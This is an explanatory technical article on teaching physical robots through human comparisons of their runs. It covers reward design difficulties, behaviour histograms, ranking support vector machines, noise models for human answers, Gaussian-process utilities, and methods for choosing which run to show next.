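# Learning from human preference feedback on physical robots

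## Ranking a robot's runs instead of writing a reward

Preference-based robot learning trains a robot from a person's judgments. The person watches the robot attempt a task and says whether the attempt was better or worse than another one. A learning program uses the answers to estimate what the person wants and to change the robot's behaviour. The method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which machines improve by trial and error. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs an engineer to write a formula that scores behaviour, but for many robot tasks nobody knows how to write a good formula, though a person can often tell which of two attempts went better.

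### States, actions, policies and rewards

In *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag gave a small wheeled robot, the e-puck, the task of driving up to a stationary robot with its lights on. They sorted what the e-puck's 52-by-39-pixel camera could show into sixteen states, which are summaries of the robot's situation at a given moment. Fifteen states combined one of five distances to the lights with one of three directions, and the sixteenth meant that no lights were in view. The e-puck could take five actions: stay put, drive forward, drive back, turn left or turn right.

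A policy is the rule by which a robot turns what it senses into actions. For the e-puck, it is a list with one action for each state, such as turning left when the lights are far away on the left. One execution of a policy is a run, which here lasted 80 time steps. Many papers call a run a "trajectory" or a "demonstration", though "demonstration" more often means that a person shows the robot how to do the task. Even this toy problem allows 5^16 policies, about 153 billion, so the robot cannot try them all.

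Reinforcement learning searches among them with the help of a reward function, a formula that scores states or actions. The e-puck might earn 1 for every time step in the state right in front of the other robot and 0 everywhere else. The algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest expected total,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h \, r(s_h)\right]$$

where π is the policy, s_h the state at step h, r the reward function and γ a number below 1, the discount factor, which makes late rewards count for less than early ones. With γ = 0.95, the value in the e-puck experiment, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.60 of an immediate one. A policy that gets to the goal sooner therefore scores higher.

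### Why robot rewards are hard to write

A simple reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else gives the algorithm nothing to learn from until the robot succeeds by accident, and a physical robot may wear out first. In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a physical robot arm with this kind of reward and described exploration under it as particularly challenging. They also needed an image classifier to detect whether the arm had succeeded.

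Engineers usually respond by shaping the reward, adding points for progress along the way. Akrour and colleagues point out that the formula must then both describe the behaviour people want and pose a search problem that an algorithm can solve. A formula that works well for the search may still describe the behaviour badly. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues warn that a simple approximate reward often produces behaviour that scores highly without satisfying anyone. One task in *OHP-RL*, in which a robot arm had to press a bell from above, shows this problem on hardware. Policies that learned without information about the operator's preferences went for quick contact and often moved sideways near the pressing surface, where a collision from the side can tip the bell over.

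In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) measured this mismatch for a quadrotor meant to fly continuous vertical loops. Their hand-written reward gave points for speed along a target circle and penalties for leaving the circle's plane and for jerky commands. Its designer then compared pairs of simulated runs by eye. Excluding ties, the reward and its designer agreed on 60.7% of the pairs, while chance would give about 50%. Merk and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the reward, since people judge a manoeuvre by its smoothness, timing and overall look, which are hard to write as a score for each instant. That is probably a large part of the explanation, but there was only one judge and the clips lasted 1.25 seconds, so some of the disagreement may come from the judge's own inconsistency.

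Sometimes a reward is hard to write because the robot cannot measure what matters. A simulator holds the exact position of every object, so a reward there can use the distance between robot and target. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) does without a simulator and uses only the robot's own log of sensor and motor values. Infra-red sensors give similar readings at different places in a maze and barely distinguish another robot from an obstacle, so the robot could not reliably compute a reward for being near its partner.

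Writing a reward is harder for a swarm, a large group of small and possibly unreliable robots. The designer knows what the group should achieve, but the reward has to go to individual robots. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) note in *APRIL* that nobody knows what the individual reward should be when the goal is defined only for the swarm. The 2011 paper compares the problem to designing an ant's behaviour so that the colony gets a given job done. Demonstrations don't solve it, because the designer doesn't know the right individual behaviour and a person can hardly play the part of one robot among many. Simulation is of limited help, because the computation it needs grows faster than the number of robots and manufacturing differences make real robots behave differently from their simulated copies. The designer can still watch the robots and say which attempt came closer to the goal.

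### What each kind of teaching asks of the person

Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, order the ways of teaching a robot by the expertise they demand.

Assigning rewards demands the most from the teacher, who must be able to score any state the robot may get into and foresee what an algorithm will do with those scores.

The next option is to demonstrate the task. The teacher performs it or steers the robot through it, and the robot either copies the behaviour or infers a reward function that explains it (inverse reinforcement learning). The teacher no longer has to supply numbers but does have to be good at the task, and the robot's body may have little in common with a human one. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) points to the difficulty of getting expert demonstrations on robots with many joints. Bıyık says in *Training Robots with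 Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that specialising a general-purpose robot model to a new task typically takes hundreds of good demonstrations, usually given by remote control.

Correcting a run is easier because the teacher only has to improve on the robot's attempt, but the teacher still has to know what a better run would look like.

Comparing two runs requires the least from the teacher, who only needs to know which run is closer to the goal, not how to do the task or whether either run is near the best possible. Unlike with demonstrations, the robot can also physically do whatever the teacher prefers, because it has just done it.

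Comparing runs gives a robot less information than a demonstration does. The answer to a two-way question carries at most one bit, and it carries a full bit only if both replies were equally likely beforehand and the person makes no mistakes. If the person errs at random one time in ten, the answer carries about 0.53 bit. A demonstration reveals a good action for every state it passes through, and a choice among five actions is worth up to 2.3 bits each time. Picking out one particular policy from the e-puck's 153 billion would take at least 38 two-way answers. The e-puck needed only about five to reach its target, because it did not have to find one particular policy and because the researchers had given it a table of how its actions change its state. Less favourable tasks take more answers, so comparing runs can take a lot of effort even though it requires little expertise. Bıyık warns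 that comparisons spare people the work of demonstrating but may require so many rounds of questions that ordinary users lose patience.

### The loop

The robot and the person go round the same four steps until the person is satisfied. The e-puck experiment went like this:

1. The robot performs a run. The e-puck drove for its 80 time steps under the current policy.
2. The person compares it with the best run so far, the one that has won the comparisons to date. The judge activated the e-puck's front sensors for "better" or its back sensors for "worse", and then put the robot back at its starting position.
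3. The robot updates its estimate of the utility, the hidden score that the method supposes the person to attach to each run. If the better run spent more time close to the lights, the estimated worth of the states close to the lights goes up.
4. The robot picks a new policy. It uses the utility estimate in place of the missing reward function, computes policies that should score well under it, and selects one to show next.

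The fourth step still uses reinforcement learning, and the comparisons provide its reward. Judging each run against a remembered favourite also saves time, since the person watches only one new run per round. The 2011 version asked the person to rank every new policy against the earlier ones.

The person's feedback is least reliable at the start and end of learning. *Programming by Feedback* describes how the early runs are so poor that the person finds them all equally irrelevant, while the late runs are all good and so similar that misjudgments become likely. Unreliable feedback then leads to worse choices of what to show next.

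### Three meanings of "during deployment"

Claims that a robot learns from people "on the real robot" or "during deployment" can refer to quite different arrangements.

In the most literal version of this approach, people judge runs of the physical robot and the robot learns from those judgments. The e-puck experiment worked this way, with the policy changing on the robot itself between runs. Nobody has to build a faithful simulator for the runs that people judge, but each judgment requires a full run and a return to the starting position.

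A simulator makes far more training practical. People judge simulated runs, and researchers then transfer the finished policy to the physical robot, a step known as sim-to-real transfer. Merk and colleagues showed their human judge 1,064 pairs of simulated drone runs and obtained 1,000 usable answers. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The policy then flew loops on a real 220-gram drone with no further training. Their settings specified 30 million simulated time steps. At the real drone's rate of fifty commands a second, training in the air would have taken about 167 hours of flying, much of it by policies that could not yet fly a loop. The human judgments used in training were all of simulated flights, and the real drone was used to test whether the policy carried over.

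Preferences can also come from interventions, where a person takes over or corrects the robot while it works. Mo and colleagues had an operator watch a physical Franka arm and override it with a six-axis mouse whenever it strayed. They treated the operator's action as preferred and the action the policy had proposed in the same state as rejected, so the operator never ranked whole runs. The arm also learned from a success reward and began with a few successful human demonstrations. This training took place in a laboratory. Bıyık envisions a kitchen robot that keeps learning after it is sold, for example when its owner stops it before it spills something, but he calls his own results in that direction preliminary.

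### From Symbrion to robot arms

In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag trace learning rewards from demonstrations to the 1990s and learning from preferences to the late 2000s. Symbrion, a European project that ran from 2008 to 2013, gave them a practical reason for their own work. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, Symbrion aimed to develop large swarms of robots that could dock with each other, share energy and computing power, and act as a single organism. University of York (2008) announced robots slightly larger than a sugar cube and mentioned rescuing earthquake victims as a possible use. Schoenauer led the Paris group's part of the project. The e-puck's task came from the need for robots to line up and attach before they can form an organism. In 2014 the group programmed a humanoid Nao robot using the same kind of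 feedback.

These systems were small, working with short lists of states or simple descriptions of a run, and with a few dozen answers at most. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues extended the idea to deep reinforcement learning, in which large neural networks serve as policies. They trained a second network, the reward model, to predict reward from people's comparisons of short clips, while the policy learned to maximise the predicted reward. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback from a non-expert was enough for most of their tasks, and about an hour was enough for some new behaviours with no obvious reward. They tested the method on simulated robots and video games.

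The same technique later became standard for adjusting large language models, but physical robots were slower to benefit. Merk and colleagues still describe real-world use as limited, and believed theirs was the first application to drone acrobatics. *PrefO2O* (2026) reports policies that learned in simulation, using preference information carried over from elsewhere, and then ran on a physical Kinova arm. They stacked one cube on another in 7 of 10 trials and put an object into a container in 6 of 10, while a rival method, PEARL, succeeded in 2 and 1. With only ten trials per task, each success rate has a wide margin of error, though the gap to PEARL is large. No person gave feedback on either task, and the arm was used only for testing.

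## Estimating what the person wants from rankings

A ranking covers only the runs that the person has watched. To find a better policy, the robot needs a utility function that also scores unseen runs, and it has to learn that function from a few dozen answers. How well it learns depends a great deal on the function's inputs.

### Why the utility scores behaviour

A policy's parameters are a poor input for the utility estimate, because similar parameters can produce very different behaviour. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour and colleagues used a small neural network as the policy, with 121 weights that determined how eight infra-red readings became two motor commands. The robot could have fitted a utility to those weights. But as Akrour and colleagues explain in *APRIL*, a slight change in the weights may tip the robot's tendency to turn left or right in front of an obstacle,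 and after that the two runs may have little in common. The person judges what the robot did, so an answer about one set of weights reveals little about similar sets.

Very different policies can also behave identically. One test in the 2011 paper used a four-by-four grid with four possible moves in each cell, which allows 4^16 policies, or about 4.3 billion. Over 16 time steps, they produce only 6,334 distinguishable behaviour descriptions, because many policies differ only in cells that the robot never reaches.

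Akrour and colleagues therefore fitted the utility to a behaviour description, a list of numbers that summarises a run. This helps because runs with similar descriptions tend to look similar to the person too. The description is not necessarily shorter than the list of weights, and in their robot experiments it could grow to almost 1,000 numbers. However, the robot cannot work backwards from a good description to a policy that would produce it, so it has to execute a policy to find out how it behaves.

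### From a sensor log to a histogram

The description uses only the sensor and motor values that the robot logs at each time step. The robot compares each reading with a stored set of typical readings, called sensorimotor states. If the reading differs from every stored state by more than a threshold ε on at least one sensor or motor, the robot adds it to the set as a new state. Akrour and colleagues set ε to 0.45.

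A run then becomes a histogram, with the share of time spent in each state:

$$\mu[i] = \frac{\text{number of time steps with a reading within } \varepsilon \text{ of state } i}{H}$$

where H is the length of the run. Suppose a run of 2,000 steps has 1,200 steps beside a wall, 600 in open space and 200 in a corner. Its description is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). If a later run discovers a fourth state, the description of the earlier run becomes (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0), and the old comparisons remain usable.

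With a histogram, nobody has to tell the robot what a wall or a corner is. But the histogram discards the order of events, so a robot that finds its partner and then loses it may get the same description as one that does the reverse. It also ignores which states are neighbours. In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour and colleagues blame this for slow learning on a simulated grid with 25 states, where the robot needed 30 answers. A person may also dislike a run because of one brief moment, which the histogram mixes in with everything else.

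Sometimes the description omits the goal. In the mountain car problem, a standard simulated test in which a car has to get to the top of a hill, the run stops when the car arrives. The top never appears in the histogram, so a utility can reward success only indirectly, through negative weights on all the other states. Making ε smaller does not help with this, and the number of states grows exponentially as the clusters get finer.

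### Fitting the weights

The 2011 method gives every state i a weight w[i] and defines the utility of a run as the weighted sum of its histogram:

$$U(\mu) = \langle w, \mu \rangle = \sum_i w[i]\,\mu[i]$$

A ranking support vector machine finds the weights. This is a standard method for learning a score from an ordering. For all pairs in which the person ranked run i above run j, it solves

$$\min_{w,\,\xi}\; \frac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_{i \succ j}\xi_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle w,\mu_i\rangle - \langle w,\mu_j\rangle \ge 1-\xi_{ij},\;\; \xi_{ij}\ge 0$$

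Under the constraint, the preferred run should score at least 1 higher than the other, and the slack ξ measures any shortfall. A slack of 0 means the pair has the full margin, a slack between 0 and 1 means the order is right but the gap is too small, and a slack above 1 means the estimate ranks the pair in the opposite order from the person. The first term keeps the weights small, and the constant C sets how strongly the objective penalizes slack.

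In an example with two states, "near the goal" and "at a wall", run A divides its time 60:40 between them, run B divides its time 20:80, and the person prefers A. The smallest weights that put A ahead by 1 are 1.25 for the goal and −1.25 for the wall. With C = 100, the setting in *APRIL*, the method produces these weights. With C = 1, the 2011 setting, it produces 0.4 and −0.4, because larger weights would add more penalty than they would remove in slack. Run A then leads by 0.32, which is 0.68 short of the required 1, so the slack is 0.68. Both solutions rank the runs correctly, but a single answer changes the estimate less when C is low.

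Some slack can remain even if the person makes no mistakes. Two places in a maze can produce the same infra-red sensor readings, so two runs may have almost identical histograms even though one ended much closer to the goal. Only very large weights could then separate their scores by a full point. The method penalises large weights, so it allows some slack instead.

The 2011 paper used every pair in the ranking, which gives 741 constraints for 39 runs. *APRIL* added only one constraint per round, between the new run and the best run so far.

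A corridor with a goal at the far end illustrates what the fitted weights mean. The description of each run records which cells the robot visited, and the judge prefers whichever run got further. If three runs reached cells 2, 4 and 8, the solution gives a weight of 1/2 to cells 3 and 4, 1/4 to cells 5 to 8, and 0 to all others. Cells beyond 8, where the robot should go next, get 0 because no run has reached them. Akrour and colleagues therefore added a bonus for behaviour unlike that of earlier runs when choosing what to show the judge. They proved that the method makes progress in this corridor if the judge never errs. With N cells, each newly generated policy has at least a 1/(eN) chance of getting exactly one cell further (about 3.7% for ten cells), and the selection rule then picks that policy.

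The weights also change in a way that ordinary reinforcement learning values do not. A state halfway to the goal may have a high weight early on, when reaching it distinguishes good runs from bad ones, and a lower weight once most runs reach it.

The e-puck experiment in *Interactive Robot Education* used its sixteen hand-defined states instead of clusters. With the discount factor γ, the utility of a run is then, up to a constant scale,

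$$\langle w,u\rangle = \sum_{h} \gamma^h\, w[s_h]$$

This sum has the same form as the one reinforcement learning maximises, with each state's weight in place of its reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore search for a policy with high estimated utility.

### Simulated mazes and scripted judges

Akrour and colleagues tested the 2011 method on three tasks and repeated each condition 41 times. In the main task, a robot had 2,000 time steps to cross a maze that a perfect robot would cross in about 1,000. Its infra-red sensors reached only six centimetres, so it could not tell apart places far from a wall. The robot reached the goal after 39 judged policies on average, compared with 140 for a search that used the judgments directly, without a learned utility.

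The learned utility helped more when two robots had to explore an arena together under the same policy, reducing the number of judgments by a factor of about ten. Their score was the number of floor tiles either robot explored while the other was close by, and most policies let them drift apart.

In the maze, the researchers also fitted the utility to the network's weights instead of behaviour descriptions. The robot learned very little, and estimating the utility worked no better than using the judgments directly. Since nothing else changed, this is good evidence for using behaviour descriptions as the input, at least with a linear utility and this kind of network.

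Novelty Search, an algorithm that looks for new behaviour without regard to preferences, worked well only on the small grid. It found a best policy there at about the 20th step, while the preference method found one at about the 30th. After 100 steps, however, Novelty Search had found two best policies and the preference method had found about 25. In the maze and the two-robot arena, Novelty Search did worse than using the judgments directly.

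The method was meant to work without a simulator, but all these experiments ran in one, called Roborobo. A script judged the runs. In the maze, it preferred the run that came closer to the goal or arrived sooner, using exact distances that a person could only estimate. The results therefore apply to an attentive judge who can measure distances very precisely. Akrour (2024), in *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, acknowledges that most research in the field still relies on simulated users, and that little is known about how well they match real ones.

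Running everything in a simulator also made it easy to overlook how many executions the method needed. Between two judged policies in the maze, the search generated ten batches of seven candidates and executed every candidate to obtain its histogram. That makes 70 unjudged executions per judgment, or about 2,600 before the robot reached the goal. The direct search reached the goal in 140 executions, each of which needed a judgment. The learned utility therefore saved the judge about a hundred decisions but required some 2,500 more executions. This tradeoff is good in a simulator but poor on a physical robot that someone has to put back at the start each time.

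### When the person may be wrong

Human answers contain preference noise because people make mistakes, don't care which run wins, or look away at the wrong moment. The support vector machine can tolerate contradictory answers by using slack variables, but it returns a single set of weights and no measure of how sure the robot should be. To estimate that uncertainty, the robot needs a model of how likely each answer is under each possible utility.

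Akrour describes the Bradley-Terry model as the most common choice. If run A has utility U(A) and run B has utility U(B), the probability that the person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{U(A)}}{e^{U(A)} + e^{U(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = U(A)-U(B)$$

The second form is the logistic function, and it depends only on the difference z. Equal runs give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Errors become rare as the difference grows, but never impossible. Many versions multiply z by a constant that represents how reliable the person is.

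In the model, the person weighs everything that matters in each comparison. But someone watching how fast a robot arm moves may not notice how close it comes to a glass, and the robot could then wrongly conclude that the glass is unimportant. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) addresses this by giving each feature of a run its own attention factor in each question. When a feature's factor is 0, the feature drops out of the formula, so the answer has no effect on that feature's estimated importance.

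Akrour and colleagues used a different model in 2013 and 2014, the ridged model. It assumes that the person makes mistakes only if the difference in utility is smaller than a margin δ:

$$P(A \succ B \mid \delta) = \begin{cases} 1 & z \ge \delta \\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{2} + \dfrac{z}{2\delta} & |z| < \delta \\[6pt] 0 & z \le -\delta \end{cases}$$

Inside the margin, the probability rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. The robot does not know δ, so the model treats every value between 0 and an upper limit M as equally likely and takes the average. For a positive z smaller than M, the average has two parts. When δ is at most z, the person is certain to answer correctly. When δ is larger, the sloping line applies:

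$$P = \frac{1}{M}\left[\int_0^{z} 1\,d\delta + \int_z^{M}\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{z}{2\delta}\right)d\delta\right] = \frac{1}{M}\left[z + \frac{M-z}{2} + \frac{z}{2}\ln\frac{M}{z}\right]$$

Collecting the terms, and using the fact that swapping the two runs turns P into 1 − P, gives a formula for both signs of z:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{z}{2M}\left(1+\ln\frac{M}{|z|}\right)$$

The probability is 1/2 when z = 0 and 1 when z is at least M. With M = 0.5, as in the e-puck experiment, a difference of z = 0.1 gives a probability of 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 + ln 5) ≈ 0.76, and a difference of z = 0.3 gives 0.5 + 0.3 × (1 + ln 1.67) ≈ 0.95.

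The model draws a new margin δ for every answer. If one δ were fixed for the whole session, a single large mistake would force the robot to assume a wide margin everywhere and rely less on the good answers too. Separate margins limit a mistake's effect to that one answer, and they also suit a person who changes their mind or several people who take turns. But the robot may learn more slowly from someone who is consistent.

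### What one answer changes

Given such a model, the robot can use Bayes' rule to estimate the person's utility. It starts with many candidate utilities, and after each answer it multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of that answer if the candidate were correct. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose only two candidates remain, both equally likely. Run A is better than run B by 0.3 under the first candidate and worse by 0.1 under the second. The person prefers A. With M = 0.5, this answer had a probability of 0.95 under the first candidate and 0.24 under the second, so the first now has a probability of about 80% and the second about 20%. If the second candidate is the true one, the person's answer was a mistake, but that candidate still has a 20% chance.

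A less likely mistake does more harm. If the first candidate is true but the person chooses B, that choice has probability 0.05 under the first candidate and 0.76 under the second, so the first candidate's probability falls from 50% to about 6%. Two correct answers to similar questions bring it back to roughly 50%, and a third raises it to about 80%. A model that assumed the person made no mistakes would have eliminated the true candidate after the wrong answer, and no later answer could have restored it.

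The e-puck experiment used the same calculation, but with sixteen weights instead of two candidates. Akrour and colleagues drew 50,000 random sets of weights, each scaled to length 1, and updated the probability of each set after every answer. Their estimate was the average of the sets, weighted by probability, and they used the spread among the sets to help choose which run to show next. The human judge made a mistake in one session, and the robot recovered from it.

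The ridged model's weakness is that, unlike the logistic model, it treats mistakes as impossible when the difference between two runs reaches M. In the e-puck experiment no two runs could differ by more than about 1.41, so with M = 0.5 the model assumed the person made no mistakes over a large part of the range. If the person touched the wrong sensor after an obviously better run, the model would permanently rule out the true utility. Christiano and colleagues guarded against such mistakes by adding a constant error rate to the Bradley-Terry model.

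To test how much a wrong M matters, Akrour and colleagues varied it on the simulated 25-state grid. The scripted judge's own limit was 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and the robot assumed the same limit or a higher one. They repeated each setting 21 times. The judge's real reliability had the largest effect on learning speed. The robot learned faster from a judge with a limit of 0.25, even when it assumed a limit of 1, than from a judge with a limit of 0.5 when it assumed the correct limit.

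However, the scripted judge with a limit of 0.25 unexpectedly made more mistakes when the robot assumed a limit of 1, although the script had not changed. The robot gave the rankings less weight, so it learned more slowly and kept showing poor runs that were hard to tell apart. The test favored the robot because the script made its mistakes according to the same formula that the robot used to interpret them, which no real person does.

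### When neither run is better

A person who sees no difference between two runs may want to call a tie. In the maze, the 2011 script declared a tie if the runs differed by less than 50 distance units or 50 time steps, but Akrour and colleagues do not specify how ties entered the optimisation. The simplest option is to leave the pair out, which discards the information that the runs were about equally good. The e-puck's judge could answer only "better" or "worse", and so had to choose more or less at random when two runs seemed equal.

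The logistic model can count a tie as half a preference for each run. It fits the tie best when the two utilities are equal, so the tie pulls their estimates together.

A more explicit approach makes the tie a third possible answer. Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, applied it to the answers of nine adults who had worn powered ankle or elbow supports. Their model adds random noise with standard deviation σ to the difference z and assumes a tie whenever the result lies between −ε and ε (a different ε from the clustering threshold):

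$$P(A) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{z-\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right), \qquad P(B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-z-\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1-P(A)-P(B)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape much like the logistic function. With the paper's settings of ε = 0.15 and σ = 0.20, two equally good options produce a tie about 55% of the time. If A is better by 0.3, the person chooses A in 77% of cases, calls a tie in 21% and chooses B in about 1%, so a tie is fairly strong evidence against a large difference.

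### Beyond linear utilities

So far the utility has been a weighted sum, which can't represent some ordinary preferences. Suppose someone wants a robot to patrol two rooms and divide its time equally between them. If the utility is linear in the share of time spent in each room, an equal split scores midway between spending all the time in the first room and spending it all in the second, so no choice of weights can make it score higher than both.

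How much this matters depends on how the states are described. The e-puck's states separated five distances to the lights, each with its own weight, so a linear utility could easily favour a middle distance. If the distance had been described by a single number, the utility could only have favoured being as close as possible or as far as possible.

*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated the problem on a physical Fetch robot that played a kind of mini-golf. The robot could vary the speed and angle of its shot, and each shot was described by only these two numbers. Ten people each assigned scores to eight targets and then compared pairs of shots. A linear utility always has its maximum near a corner of the robot's range, for instance at full speed and far to the left, so it cannot represent a preference for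 a target in the middle. Adding the distances to all eight targets would have solved this, but someone would have had to supply them, because the robot had no information about where the targets were.

Their solution was a Gaussian process, which does not fix the shape of the utility in advance. It assumes that the utilities of any set of runs follow a joint normal distribution and that similar runs have similar utilities. A kernel function measures the similarity. A common kernel for two descriptions x and x' is

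$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_h \left(\frac{x_h-x'_h}{\ell_h}\right)^2\right)$$

The length scale ℓ determines how far an answer's influence reaches, and σ_f sets how widely the utilities may vary. If each run is described by a single number and ℓ = 0.3, the utilities of two runs 0.1 apart have a correlation of 0.95, which falls to 0.01 for runs 0.9 apart. An answer about one run therefore raises or lowers the estimates for nearby runs and leaves distant ones almost unchanged, so the utility can have a peak anywhere.

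To fit the process, Bıyık and colleagues looked for the utilities f that maximise

$$\sum_i \ln\Phi\!\left(\frac{f(A_i)-f(B_i)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right) - \frac{1}{2} f^{\top}K^{-1}f$$

where A_i is the preferred run in comparison i, f in the second term lists the utilities of all the compared runs and K holds the kernel values for every pair of them. The first term rewards agreement with the answers. The second penalises utilities that change abruptly between similar runs, a job comparable to that of the penalty on large weights in the support vector machine.

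Comparisons make the calculation harder than numerical scores would. A Gaussian process that learns from scores with normally distributed noise remains a Gaussian process, and the update has exact formulas. *Fully sequential Gaussian process regression for preference learning* (2026) explains that after even one comparison the result is no longer a Gaussian process, because the answer reveals only which run is better. The usual remedy is the Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable utilities and places a normal distribution around them with a matching curvature. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) notes that sampling is an alternative. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) still calls Gaussian processes the standard choice in many methods that search for a good setting through comparisons.

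In the golf experiment, each method received 15 answers per person. The Gaussian process correctly predicted 74% of the answers to further questions, compared with 62% for the linear utility. The robot also played the shot that each method considered best, and people rated the Gaussian process's shots 6.9 out of 9 and the linear utility's 3.4. The ratings are more convincing than the prediction accuracies, which rest on only five test questions per person. The robot only had to choose a speed and an angle, so no policy needed training.

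The researchers deliberately picked a task that a linear utility cannot handle. In their simulations with scripted judges, the linear utility learned faster whenever the true preferences were linear, but the Gaussian process eventually caught up.

Gaussian processes also need short descriptions. Bıyık and colleagues assume a small number of features because many would make the computation heavy, so a histogram with hundreds of states would be a poor match. The length scale and noise level must also be set, and *Programming by Feedback* cites earlier work which found that a few answers are not enough to tune them well. Baek and colleagues fixed the noise and tie settings in advance and used the same values for everyone. Neural reward models can work with much richer descriptions, but Akrour estimates that current methods using them need more than 500 answers, which he considers unrealistic.

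## Choosing which behaviour to show next

With only a few dozen answers, the robot should avoid questions whose answers it can already predict. There are hardly any such questions before the first answer. The e-puck method began by treating all directions of the weights as equally likely, so any two different runs split the candidate utilities in half, and a random pair was as good as any other if the person could tell the runs apart. Random pairs waste more questions as the estimate improves. If the robot can predict an answer with 95% confidence, the answer gives it at most 0.29 bit of information. Random policies also tend to perform badly, and a person comparing two failures may have no real preference.

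The robot learns little if it shows only the policy with the highest expected utility. It already predicts that the person will like that policy, so a favourable answer changes little. The support vector machine also gives a weight of 0 to states that no run has visited, so a policy gains no expected utility by visiting them.

### Expected utility of selection

A better rule came from research on recommender systems. An online shop that shows a customer several products wants at least one of them to suit the customer, and it also wants to learn from the choice. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, showed that the same set of products can do both jobs best. The criterion is the expected utility of selection, the expected worth of whichever option the person will pick. For runs A and B it is

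$$\mathrm{EUS}(A,B) = P(A \succ B)\;\mathbb{E}[U(A)\mid A \succ B] + P(B \succ A)\;\mathbb{E}[U(B)\mid B \succ A]$$

If the person makes no mistakes, this is simply the expected value of the larger of the two utilities.

Suppose the person likes either fast runs or gentle ones, and the robot considers both equally likely. The best run so far is worth 0.5 in either case. Candidate X is worth 0.6 in either case, while candidate Y is worth 0.9 to someone who likes fast runs and 0.1 to someone who likes gentle ones. A candidate's score is the expected worth of the run the person keeps after seeing it. If the robot shows X, the person will pick it, so the score is 0.6. If the robot shows Y, a person who likes fast runs picks Y and a person who likes gentle runs keeps the best run so far, so the score is (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7. The robot therefore shows Y, even though X is worth more on average (0.6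 versus 0.5). The formula assumes that a bad run does no harm because the person can reject it, which is not always true on hardware.

Expected posterior utility measures the value of a question more directly. It is the expected worth of the best policy π that the robot could choose after hearing the answer:

$$\mathrm{EPU}(A,B) = P(A \succ B)\,\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[U(\pi)\mid A \succ B] + P(B \succ A)\,\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[U(\pi)\mid B \succ A]$$

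If the person rejects Y, the robot knows that they like gentle runs and can switch to X, which is worth 0.6. Asking about Y therefore has an expected posterior utility of (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75. If these three runs are the only options, the possible questions compare as follows:

| Pair shown | Expected utility of selection | Expected posterior utility |
|---|---|---|
| Best run so far and X | 0.60 | 0.60 |
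| Best run so far and Y | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| X and Y | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Expected posterior utility takes a lot of computation because each maximum in the formula requires a search for the best policy. Akrour and colleagues point out in *Interactive Robot Education* that the robot would have to solve two control problems for every pair it considers. Computing the expected utility of selection requires only the utilities of the two runs in the pair.

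For any given pair, the expected utility of selection is never higher than the expected posterior utility, since the robot can always adopt the run that the person picked. But the highest value over all pairs is the same for both criteria if the person makes no mistakes. *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) proves this by replacing each run in a pair with the policy that would be best if the person picked that run. In the example, this turns "best run so far and Y" into "X and Y". The new pair's expected utility of selection is at least as high as the old pair's expected posterior utility, because the person can now take the better of the two replacements. So the pair with the highest expected utility of selection is also the best question, and the robot can find it using that criterion, which takes less computation.

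Mistakes can make the two maxima differ, but only slightly, because people mostly err when the runs are nearly equal and a wrong choice loses little utility. Under the logistic model, the average loss from mistakes peaks at 0.28, when the utilities differ by 1.28 and the person picks the worse run 22% of the time. For the ridged model, Akrour and colleagues proved that the best expected utility of selection is at most about M/19.6 below the best expected posterior utility. For the e-puck, M was 0.5, so this bound is about 0.025. In the example, the same noise lowers the score for showing X from 0.60 to 0.576 and the score for showing Y from 0.70 to 0.696, so the robot would still show Y.

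### How APRIL approximates the criterion

The exact criterion averages over all utilities that fit the answers so far, which takes too much computation when behaviour descriptions are long. In *APRIL*, Akrour and colleagues replaced the average with two fits of the ranking support vector machine for each candidate run. One fit assumes that the person will prefer the new run and gives weights w⁺. The other assumes that the person will prefer the best run so far and gives weights w⁻. The score is

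$$\mathrm{AEUS} = \frac{1}{F(w^+)}\langle w^+, u_{\text{new}}\rangle + \frac{1}{F(w^-)}\langle w^-, u_{\text{best}}\rangle$$

where u is a run's behaviour description and F is the quantity that the support vector machine minimises. F is high when only large weights or a lot of slack can reconcile the assumed answer with the earlier ones, so the method treats that answer as unlikely. The fit for w⁺ also gives positive weight to states that only the new run visited. The score can therefore favour exploration without the separate novelty bonus of the 2011 method. The factors 1/F don't add up to 1, so the result ranks candidates but is not itself an expected utility.

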